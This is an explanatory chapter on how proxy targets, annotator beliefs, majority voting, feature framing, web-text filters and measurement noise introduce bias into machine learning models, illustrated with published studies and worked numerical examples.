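Developers rarely begin with a proxy. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how one team arrived at the proxy it used. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American company they call DataVector. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold those details to dealers as leads. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

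The staff had different ideas about quality, but agreed that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance. Since dealers have different rules, the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so there was too little data to learn from. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. Business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the team decided to predict whether someone's score was above 500.

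Credit scores had become a proxy for dealers' decisions, which were a proxy for whether a person could get finance, which was a proxy for the quality of a lead. Even this didn't work, because the scores came in ranges. One range, 476–525, straddled the threshold, and the models did little better than chance on people in it. The company halted the project two months later.

Each version of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching people with dealers gives almost everyone some chance, but it reproduces any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. A threshold of 500 might lead dealers to consider people they would previously have ignored, but it excludes everyone below 500, including people a dealer would have financed. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. They report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice, and that business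 requirements and the available data influenced it much more.

Interviews with other data scientists suggest that this is common. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, spoke to fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. The participants wanted a label that captured the right concept and was also easy to predict, simple to explain, cheap to collect and usable in other places. They were often flexible about the concept but much stricter about accuracy. One would proceed only if a model's AUROC reached 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

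Another participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney disease, which was closely related to blood measurements already among the features. The model did better partly because the new question was easier. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been more careful with a model for clinical use.

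A third case involved the "academic work ethic" of college students. The data scientist predicted each student's grades from standardized test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. This had some support, since students with low scores on the measure were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions matched later graduation and dropout fairly well. But illness or a night job can also push a student's grades below the prediction. If one group of students has to work more hours at paid jobs, the label will mark that group as lazier.

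The fifteen participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how often such compromises happen. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested one of the pressures in an experiment. They asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to choose a label for a model that would identify students whose grades had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic or, in another task, students whose mental health had suffered. Participants could use any of ten yes-or-no survey answers, or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible labels. A computer trained a model on each label they tried and immediately reported the share of positive cases the model found.

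Each participant did two tasks, using two of four versions of the software. One version made no recommendations and one recommended the labels that were easiest to predict. The other two also showed how relevant each label was to the goal. Without relevance scores, participants chose labels that were easier to predict but significantly less relevant, by more than one standard deviation. Even in the version with no recommendations, participants began with relevant labels and drifted toward predictable ones as the results came in. They didn't seem to notice, since participants using all four versions described their final choices as moderately relevant.

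Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. They chose survey questions for which relevance and predictability conflicted, so the experiment doesn't show how often the two conflict in practice. Experts might also be less prone to the bias than students were. Still, the experiment suggests that bad proxies persist partly because developers can measure precisely how well a model predicts its label, but usually have no measure of how well the label matches the goal.

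### Who decides what is offensive?

Many tasks have no cost or credit score to use as a label, so developers pay people, called annotators, to judge each case. Social media companies, for example, use models to find hate speech, and the models learn from posts that annotators have marked as offensive or harmless. Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences between chatbot answers, which are a similar kind of label.

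Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets with markers of African American English tended to be rated more offensive in several widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English or came from people who identified as African American.

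A correlation alone doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, since the tweets might have differed in content. The researchers therefore told annotators that a tweet was in African American English, and found that they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The words of the tweet had not changed, so at least some of the original ratings depended on annotators not recognizing the dialect. Some annotators may have become more lenient because they didn't want to seem prejudiced, but even then, the label depended on the instructions as well as the tweet.

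*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined whether annotators' own beliefs affect their ratings. In the study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five posts contained harmless swearing, five were in African American English, and five were hostile to Black people but contained no swear words. One hostile post complained that there was no white history month. Participants also answered questions about their politics, views on free speech and attitudes to race.

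Annotators' ratings varied more with their beliefs than with their race. The researchers used an established questionnaire to measure racist beliefs, such as the denial that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on it tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one.) People who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to find the posts more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 and White participants 3.59. A developer who recruits annotators of different races may therefore still miss most of the variation in their judgments.

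Annotators with more racist beliefs and more conservative politics tended to rate posts attacking Black people as less offensive than other annotators did. They tended to rate posts in African American English, a dialect that many Black people use, as more offensive. Moving the threshold for "offensive" would correct one of these errors only by making the other worse.

The researchers repeated the study in conditions closer to real annotation, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, and again found a link between racist beliefs and lower ratings of anti-Black posts. Both studies were limited to people in the United States, and neither could show that the beliefs caused the ratings. Whether they did hardly matters to a developer, because changing the raters would change the labels either way.

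### What majority voting does to minority readings

Developers usually collect several ratings for each post and combine them by averaging or by majority vote. This works well when annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of five is right about 94% of the time.

The same arithmetic works against a minority that is right. Suppose 20% of annotators know a dialect well enough to see that a certain kind of post is harmless, while the other 80% find it offensive. With one randomly chosen annotator per post, 20% of these posts get the correct label. With a majority vote of five annotators, about 6% do, and with a vote of eleven, about 1%. Adding more annotators from the same pool therefore makes the labels on these posts more consistent but less accurate.

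A more diverse pool of annotators can still produce biased labels if a majority vote decides each label. In the larger study by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, each post had six annotators: two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black people. If the two Black annotators agreed with each other but not with anyone else, they would lose the vote four to two. Averages preserve a little more information, but they can also hide disagreement. Six ratings of 3 have the same average as three ratings of 1 and three of 5, although the annotators disagree only in the second case.

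The researchers recommend that developers keep each rating, along with information about who gave it, instead of reducing the ratings to a single decision. A model could then predict how different readers would respond to a post. Someone would still have to decide whose response determines whether the post stays up, but that decision would be visible.

Using a model as the annotator doesn't remove this choice. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared human ratings with those of Perspective API, a popular tool for detecting toxic comments. For anti-Black posts, the tool's scores were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs. A developer who used it to label new data would pass this viewpoint on to the next model, and there would be no disagreement between annotators to reveal it.

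A model's labels can agree well with people's judgments and still be biased. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a language model produced the relevance scores by rating how close each label's description was to the goal. They compared its ratings with those of four students using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. For mental health, the model's agreement with the students averaged 0.44, and the students' agreement with each other averaged 0.45. For grades, the figures were 0.64 and 0.49. The model thus agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring if the students were right, but a model can also repeat a misunderstanding that most people share. Because the same model labels every case, its mistakes don't cancel out as the separate mistakes of many annotators might.

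### A perfect score on biased labels

Biased labels can hide the harm they do. Suppose, for example, that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and that exactly half of each group is qualified for a job. Assessors judge everyone in A correctly but reject one in five of the qualified people in B. They therefore label 500 people in A and 400 in B as qualified.

Suppose one model learns the assessors' habits so well that it reproduces every label, while another correctly identifies every qualified person. The developer tests both on cases that the same assessors labelled.

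| | Model that copies the assessors | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the labels | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy in truth | 95% | 100% |
| Qualified people accepted in A | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Qualified people accepted in B | 400 of 500 | 500 of 500 |

The test ranks the models in the wrong order. The model that is always right accepts the 100 qualified people in B whom the assessors rejected, and the test counts each acceptance as a mistake. A fairness test using the same labels would be just as misleading. According to those labels, the copying model makes no errors in either group, so its error rates are equal, while the accurate model appears to favor B by accepting 100 unqualified people. Passi and Barocas point out that when training and test data contain the same labelling errors, nobody can tell from the data when the model is making a mistake.

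### Can weights undo the bias?

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, propose correcting for biased labels by changing how much each case counts in training, while leaving the labels as they are. They prefer this to altering the labels, which the law might treat as falsifying data.

In the example, the labels mark 40% of group B as qualified, but the true figure is 50%. A simple version of the repair gives each person in B whom the assessors accepted a weight of 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25, and each person they rejected a weight of 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.833. The 400 accepted people then count as 500, and so do the 600 rejected people. This raises the accepted share to 50% and keeps group B's total weight at 1,000. Group A needs no correction, so everyone in it keeps a weight of 1.

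Jiang and Nachum derive their weights from an assumption about the assessors. They suppose that the assessors try to be accurate, and that their labels stay as close to the truth as is possible with a given amount of bias. For the fairness measure that requires equal average predictions, it follows that the bias multiplies the odds of a favorable label by the same number for everyone in a group. (The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.) The developer can reverse this:

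true odds = recorded odds × r,

where r is the weight on favorable labels divided by the weight on unfavorable ones. Here r = 1.25 / 0.833 = 1.5. The recorded odds for group B are 0.4 / 0.6, or two to three, and multiplying by 1.5 gives even odds, which is correct.

Jiang and Nachum prove that, under their assumption, training on the weighted cases is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. In practice the developer doesn't know r, so their algorithm searches for it. It trains a model and checks whether the model predicts the favorable label less often for one group. If so, it raises the weight on that group's favorable labels, lowers the weight on its unfavorable ones, and trains again.

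The weights may correct the average for a group but leave the predictions for individuals wrong. Suppose that half of B has strong applications, and 80% of these people are qualified, while the other half has weak applications and 20% are qualified. If assessors reject one in five qualified people regardless of the application, 64% of the first half and 16% of the second will be labelled qualified. The weights change these figures to about 73% and 22%, rather than the true 80% and 20%. The correction is inexact because the weights multiply everyone's odds of being labelled qualified by the same number, whereas the assessors reduced everyone's probability by the same proportion.

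Sometimes reweighting cannot correct the bias. If the assessors rejected everyone in B who had gone to evening college, that group would have no favorable labels to weight more heavily. A model flexible enough to learn this pattern would keep rejecting members of that group whatever the weights.

More basically, the developer has to know what the true labels would look like overall. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels already satisfy the chosen fairness measure. If the measure is equal average predictions, they are assuming that the same share of each group is really qualified. The recorded labels can't confirm this, because very different situations would produce the same 400 acceptances and 600 rejections in group B.

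| Truly qualified in B | What the assessors did | Correct weight on acceptances | Correct weight on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Made no mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | Rejected one in five qualified people | 1.25 | 0.833 |
| 600 | Rejected one in three qualified people | 1.5 | 0.667 |

If only 400 people in B are qualified, weights of 1.25 and 0.833 introduce an error into labels that had none. If 600 are qualified, the same weights remove only part of the bias. More data from the same assessors would not distinguish between these cases, because they would still label 40% of B as qualified.

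The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the dataset. New assessors could review a random sample of applications without knowing anyone's group, although they might share the old assessors' ideas about what a good applicant looks like. An employer could hire some of the people it would normally reject and see how they perform, but most employers never observe this, which is the problem of selective labels again. Obermeyer and colleagues could also measure illness from patients' blood tests and diagnoses, so they could show that the cost label was misleading for Black patients without assuming that Black and White patients were equally sick. The Black patients in their study had more chronic conditions on average, 1.9 compared with 1.2, so a repair that assumed equal health would have left them with too few places.

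## What is lost when raw input is turned into features?

A model can fail even when its dataset includes the right people and records the right answer for each of them, because the features can leave out what the answer depends on. To turn raw input into features, someone has to decide what counts as one case, how much of its surroundings to include and how to record it. These choices are the framing of the data.

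### Six framing choices

Choices about what to record, and how, shape even measurements that look untouched. *Why Data Is Never Raw* (Barrowman, 2018) describes a meter that measures noise in a factory. It registers changes in air pressure, adjusts them for the sensitivity of the human ear, discards readings that contain a crash or a car horn, and averages the rest over some interval. The operator who downloads the averages calls them raw data, and the factory manager may treat the operator's summary as raw data too. The table lists four choices besides the meter's filter and time window.

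| Choice | Example | What the features no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A moderation tool judges one comment at a time | What the comment was answering |
| Time window | A meter reports one average noise level per hour | Whether the noise was steady or came in bursts |
| Crop | A developer trims a photograph to the animal in it | The water or grass around the animal |
| Categories | A form groups Koreans, Filipinos and Khmer as "Asian" | Any difference between them |
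| Threshold | A driver counts as drunk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% | How impaired the driver was |
| Filter | A meter discards readings with a car horn in them | That anyone sounded a horn |

Turning raw input into features loses information when different cases get the same features. Suppose a lender records how many payments each applicant missed in the past year. An applicant who missed three payments last winter and has paid on time since gets the same entry as one who missed the three most recent payments. The entry is accurate for both applicants, but no model can use it to tell them apart.

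In the dispute over PULSE, Yann LeCun argued that deep learning needs few hand-designed features because it works from raw input. Using raw input removes some framing choices, but not all of them. A model trained on the pixels of a photograph still depends on how someone cropped it, and a language model trained on whole web pages gets only the pages that passed a filter.

### Why data travel without their context

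In *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that large datasets leave out context and nuance by design, so that data can be shared between institutions and added up. Nguyen gives every student essay a page of comments and a letter grade. The comments can focus on originality in one paper and on how precisely another explains Aristotle, and they can refer to conversations that only the student would remember. But a dean can't average thousands of comments, and an employer wouldn't understand many of them. Other institutions can use the grade because it leaves all of this out.

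Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who describes information as communication between people who don't know each other and so have no personal basis for understanding. In one of Porter's examples, land was measured in "hides", each the amount needed to support an average family. Measuring a hide required knowing the soil, the fish in the river and how both fared in a drought, whereas anyone can measure an acre. Societies tended to switch from hides to acres when distant officials took over from local ones, and the new records didn't show how many people a piece of land could feed.

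Categories lose information in a similar way. Nguyen also describes the work of Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, scholars of classification who point out that categories preserve the differences between groups and discard the differences within them. The international system for coding causes of death and injury had separate codes for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in nature it had only "fall from a cliff" and "other fall", which covered trees, haystacks and embankments. Bowker and Star conclude that the system served people in towns better than people in the country. A model trained on these codes could learn how dangerous it is to fall from a bed but not from a tree, even if every doctor filled in every form correctly.

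An unnamed researcher at Rockefeller University largely agreed with Nguyen in a published reply, *The Bondage of Data Tyranny* (2024), but defended some arbitrary lines. Some 15-year-olds are responsible and some 45-year-olds are immature, but a society still needs a voting age if the law is to treat citizens equally. This is a serious argument for framing, because a police officer who judges drunkenness by eye can consider more than a breathalyzer does but can also judge some groups more harshly. Nguyen accepts that relying on local experts can let in corruption and personal bias, and recommends combining both kinds of judgment.

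Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the trade-off applies only to data combined from many people in many settings. Someone who studies one person in one setting can recover the context. He also asks why data collectors select data in advance when they could collect every type and look for patterns. His first point is right, but machine learning mostly uses combined data. His second suggestion has a statistical problem.

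### How leaving things out can help

Least squares, one of the simplest learning methods, shows the cost of keeping everything. It predicts the label as a weighted sum of the features and chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error on the training cases. Because the training labels contain noise, each weight comes out slightly wrong. The resulting excess error is the average squared error on new cases, beyond the noise that no model could predict. With n training cases, p features and a noise variance of σ², its expected value is

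σ² × p / (n − p − 1).

With n cases, p features and a noise variance of σ², each estimated weight has an average squared error of σ² / (n − p − 1), and the errors of the p weights add up. For 100 cases, 50 features and a noise variance of 1, the avoidable error is 50/49, or about 1.02, which is roughly as large as the unavoidable error from noise.

Suppose only five of the features affect the label. A developer who keeps those five and drops the other 45 reduces the excess error to 5/94, or about 0.05. Even if the 45 were measured accurately, they added error because the model had to estimate a weight for each, and 100 cases were too few to show that those weights should be zero.

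The developer might also drop a feature that matters. Suppose a sixth feature affects the label with a coefficient of 0.3. Without it, the model misses a part of the label with variance 0.3² = 0.09, which also adds a little noise to training. The table compares the excess error of the two models.

| Training cases | All 50 features | Five features, with the sixth missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.15 |
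| 551 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

With 100 cases, losing the sixth feature does little harm compared with the benefit of removing 44 useless ones. With 10,000 cases, the model could have learned all 50 weights almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error comes from the developer's choice of features. The same choice can therefore be sensible for a small dataset and harmful for a large one. A developer who knew which features mattered would keep all six at either size, but developers often have to guess.

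The formula assumes that the label is a weighted sum of the features plus independent noise, that the features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and that the developer chose which features to keep without looking at the training labels. Choosing them by their performance on the same 100 cases would reduce the benefit. If the features were correlated, those that remained could partly stand in for the missing one, so dropping it would add less than 0.09 to the error. Many newer methods shrink doubtful weights toward zero instead of deleting features, which gives some of the benefit without adding the full error. The 0.09 is also an average over everyone, and the same omission can increase the error more for one group than for another.

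### Why framing cannot add information

Framing helps by making a pattern easier to find with limited data. It can't tell the model anything that wasn't in the raw input. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this precise. Let Y be the answer, X the raw input and Z the features that a developer computes from X. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the raw input can compute the features from it and then apply any rule that uses them, but someone who has only the features can't always reconstruct the raw input. The two sides are equal if the features keep everything relevant, as when a developer converts temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

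The theorem applies only if the features come from the raw input alone. A developer who looks up the average income in each applicant's neighborhood adds information from another dataset.

Suppose a social media platform collects 1,000 messages that contain a slur. In 600 of them, the writer, usually a member of the group that the slur targets, uses it in a friendly way. In the other 400, someone uses it as an attack. The speaker and the setting together determine which is which. If the features record only the word, all 1,000 cases look the same, and the uncertainty about each one is

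−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits,

almost as much as for the toss of a fair coin. Any fixed rule must flag every message or none. The first option removes 600 friendly messages, and the second leaves up 400 attacks.

Suppose also that group members wrote 600 of the messages, 540 of them friendly, and that outsiders wrote 400, 60 of them friendly. The table shows how much each additional detail helps.

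| What the features record | Remaining uncertainty | Fewest possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The word | 0.97 bits | 400 |
| The word and whether the speaker belongs to the group | 0.53 bits | 120 |
| The word, the speaker and the setting | 0 bits | 0 |

This dataset meets the usual standards. It can be representative, and every label is correct. A million more messages in the same format would give the model a more precise estimate of the 60%, but would not help it classify any one message. Making friendly and hostile messages equally common would raise the uncertainty to one bit.

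### Reclaimed slurs in practice

Real posts are close to this example. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing one of three slurs and asked members of the targeted communities how each post used the word. The annotators saw text without clear signals of who had written it or why. Their agreement for the three slurs was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Missing context only partly explains the low agreement, since interviews suggested that people with different life experiences also read the same words differently. The study had just 21 annotators, all recruited through networks for AI researchers.

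In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems on these posts. A majority vote had labeled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses. The systems' agreement with the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time, and only two systems beat that, both after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to their instructions. A system called WildGuard flagged all of the reclaimed posts and nearly all of the hostile ones.

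The lack of information about the speaker can't explain all of these errors. The systems were given the whole post, which often contains clues about who is speaking, and some used those clues better than others. WildGuard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Most of the systems were also small and about two years old. The annotators disagreed with each other too, which limits how well any system could match the majority.

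In one attempted repair, the researchers changed the rule without adding information. They told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language did not violate the policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for hostile ones. The model recognized many more reclaimed posts, but Chance and Chang concluded that it had become more lenient overall and no better at telling the two uses apart.

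Information about the speaker is hard to add to a model, because the model often has to infer it from incomplete signals even though the platform may know who is speaking. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), Tedeschini and Fasulo trained one model to pick up signals about users and combined it with a second model that had learned to detect hate speech. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combination did about as well as a strong model that used only the text.

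### Is the background of a photograph signal or noise?

Cropping a photograph to the labeled object can remove background information that helps a model identify the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much image models rely on backgrounds. They separated the objects from the backgrounds in ImageNet photographs from nine categories, such as dogs, birds, fish and vehicles. Models trained on the backgrounds alone identified the right category about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

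The researchers then pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. Models trained on ordinary photographs were 6 to 22 percentage points less accurate when the new background came from a random category than when it came from the object's own category. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made a model name the background's category instead of the object's.

They also trained a model on objects with random backgrounds so that, as with a tight crop, the background could not help predict the label. The table compares this model with one trained on the original photographs.

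| Test images | Result of training with random backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Objects on random backgrounds | 17.3 points more accurate |
| Objects on backgrounds that consistently suggest a wrong category | 22.3 points more accurate |
| Original photographs | Less accurate |

Models trained on the original photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of them correctly. The background was useful context in these pictures, but it would become misleading if people used the model where objects appear in unusual surroundings, such as a fish market. A developer can't tell from the training photographs whether the background will help or mislead, so they have to know where people will use the model.

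Better models make the choice less stark. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to get more information from backgrounds and be misled by them less. Researchers still use similar methods to separate the information in an object from the information in its background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), for example, tests recognition of objects cut out and placed on black, white or random-noise backgrounds.

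### Does the rest of the conversation help?

Most systems for detecting hate speech and toxic comments still judge one comment at a time, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Without the rest of the conversation, a comment such as "Great argument!" could be praise or sarcasm.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often context changes a comment's label. They gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%), and the group with context labelled nine of these toxic and four harmless. Menini and colleagues found a larger effect in the opposite direction when they relabelled 8,000 tweets. The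 share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when annotators could read the earlier messages.

Framing therefore affects labels as well as features. If neither the annotators nor the model can see the conversation, they may make the same mistakes, and a test on similar labels won't reveal those mistakes. If only the annotators can see it, the labels will be better, but they will depend on information that the model doesn't have.

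Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that giving the model the conversation helped, although they tried several types of model and trained them on 20,000 newly labelled comments. Variance may explain this, because the previous comment adds a lot of text to the input but rarely changes the answer. Of the 10,000 comments that annotators labelled with context, only 151 were toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), a follow-up by the same team, likewise says that context-dependent comments seem too rare for models to learn from easily.

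*Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) used a dataset in which context matters more often. It has about 25,000 Reddit comments, and annotators who had read the preceding thread judged context crucial for about a third of the abusive ones. The table shows results for three models. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of abusive comments a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

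| What the model received | F1 | Correct when context was crucial | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comment alone | 0.745 | 70.7% | 81.7% |
| The comment and earlier ones, joined into one text | 0.742 | 70.8% | 82.3% |
| The same comments, with links showing who replied to whom | 0.762 | 74.1% | 84.2% |

Joining the comments into one text made almost no difference, but preserving the reply structure helped. In one example, the comment "No u" was part of a chain of replies that began three steps earlier with a homophobic insult. The model without context missed the abuse, but the model with reply links detected it. That model also did better on comments that annotators could judge without context, so the use of context may not explain the whole improvement.

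Adding context also helps only if the model has learned to use it. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. For many posts, a language model wrote an imaginary comment before the post and another after it. Leading moderation tools agreed with annotators from the targeted group on 63.6% of posts overall, but on only 59.6% of the posts with added conversation. The researchers then trained a model on their labels, and it improved on existing tools most on the posts with conversation. That model had also learned from members of the targeted groups, so context alone doesn't explain its advantage. Results might also differ on real conversations.

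### Filters that remove people's writing

Filters discard whole cases before training begins. Developers of language models usually start with Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and remove most of it to find clean, well-written text. They have to filter billions of pages with little computation per page, so they rely on crude features.

One widely used dataset, C4, left out every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list came from a search engine, where it had kept those words out of automatic suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the missing pages in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They used a program to estimate the dialect of each page and found these removal rates:

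| Estimated dialect | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Only 31% of the removed pages examined fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage, were especially likely to be removed. As in the slur example, the word list captured only whether a word was present, so it treated a medical article and a pornographic one alike.

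The dialect estimates are also rough. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) asked speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the same program had assigned to their dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Some of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The removal rates therefore describe pages that the program classified as African American English, which are not quite the same as pages written by African Americans.

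Newer filters often score a page's quality by how closely it resembles a set of reference texts, such as Wikipedia articles and books. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues argue that any choice of reference texts expresses a view about whose language is good. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts that the filter used for GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher scores to writing from larger schools in wealthier and more urban areas. The same review notes that ordinary cleaning of tabular data can also remove the records of disadvantaged groups and make models less fair.

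Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, applied ten filters to pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. Many of the differences in what the filters removed had more to do with subject than with quality. One set of rules, which checks things like page length, repetition and symbols, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. It removed 42% of pages by jewelry designers and 16% of those by counsellors. Its removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Filters meant to keep only English pages also removed some English writing from countries where people mix it with other languages.

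Later filters have not solved the problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 on web pages that a program had classified by dialect, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which suggests that using such examples does not always favor the mainstream. Pages in African American English made up at most about 0.2% of each of the 12 training collections they examined, and Deas and colleagues suspect that this scarcity is due more to the choice of sources than to the filters.

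Developers accept these losses because they expect filtered text to produce better models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that this depends on scale. The researchers trained models of different sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million adjustable numbers, learned more from most of the filtered versions than from the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million, given enough training, did best with no filter. The larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

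This resembles the result for least squares, except that computing power is scarce instead of training cases, and the filter removes whole pages instead of features. In both settings, leaving material out helps a learner with few resources and hinders one with many. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using no filter might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They measured how well the models predicted text but not how the models treated different groups, so the results don't show how filtering affects a language model's biases.

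Whether a filter appears to improve a model also depends on the test. *FineVision* (2025), which presents a large dataset for models that handle both images and text, reports that removing examples with low quality scores generally did not improve its models. It also cites evidence from 2024 that keeping only images with English captions raised scores on tests centered on Western countries, but made models worse at understanding other cultures and at serving underrepresented social and economic groups.

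## Why can losing the same detail for everyone harm one group more?

C4's word list removed far more pages in some dialects than in others, but a model's errors can be unequal across groups even when every record loses the same amount of detail. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for least-squares linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. They ruled out the usual explanations by assuming correct labels, unlimited training data, the same rule connecting the true features to the label in both groups, and equally large random error in measuring those features for everyone.

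The model's errors still differ between groups if the groups have different means or variances (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that we should expect any two groups, however defined, to differ in both the mean and the variance of their risk.

### How noise flattens a prediction

Suppose a university wants to predict students' final marks, which depend only on how well they know the subject (their true score). The university sees only the result of a short test, which equals the true score plus random noise. Half the students belong to group A, whose true scores average 60, and half to group B, whose true scores average 40. True scores have a variance of 100 within each group, and the noise has a variance of 50 for everyone.

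Each group's average is 10 points from the overall average of 50, which adds 10² = 100 to the variance. True scores therefore have a total variance of 200, and test scores a variance of 200 + 50 = 250. The straight line that best predicts true scores from test scores has the slope

variance of true scores / variance of test scores = 200 / 250 = 0.8,

so the prediction is 50 + 0.8 × (test score − 50). Without noise the slope would be 1. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. It makes sense because a student who scores 80 is more likely to be a 75 who got lucky than an 85 who got unlucky, as there are more students at 75. The line predicts 74 for that student. More students would not make the line steeper, because the slope depends on the variances and not on the number of cases.

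The model predicts an average of 58 for group A and 42 for group B. It underrates A by 2 points and overrates B by 2, although it doesn't know who belongs to which group. It treats individuals alike: anyone with a true score of 70 gets a prediction of 66 on average, and anyone with a true score of 30 gets 34. But most of the students above 50 are in A, so A gets most of the underrating. In general, the gap between the groups' average errors is

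noise variance / variance of test scores × difference in group averages = 50 / 250 × 20 = 4 points.

If the university uses these predictions to award scholarships, the error harms group A. If the score were a risk of default, the same error would help the riskier group. Attenuation also narrows the gap between the groups' average predictions from 20 points to 16. The error is therefore not introduced unfairness, which requires a wider gap in the predictions than in the labels.

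The relative size of the groups matters too. If A makes up 80% of the students, the overall average is 56, and the line fits A better. It underrates A by 0.9 points and overrates B by 3.7. The average squared error is about 36 for A and 49 for B, compared with 40 for both when the groups were equal in size. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so the difference isn't caused by a shortage of data about B.

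The model can also be less accurate for one group when the groups differ only in variance. Suppose both groups average 50, but the variance is 50 in one and 150 in the other. The model's predictions are not too high or too low on average for either group, but its squared error is about 28 for the first and 39 for the second. The flattened line is least accurate for people far from the average, and the more varied group has more of them.

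A model with perfect features could ignore who else is in the dataset when it predicts someone's mark. With noisy features, the best prediction also depends on the other people in the dataset, because they determine which true scores are likely. Something similar happens in recommendation systems. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025) proves that when a system measures everyone's tastes with the same symmetric error, it recommends minority content no more often than the minority's share of the population, and usually less. If the system has no information about tastes, its best guess for each person is whatever the majority likes.

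### What happens when the model knows the group

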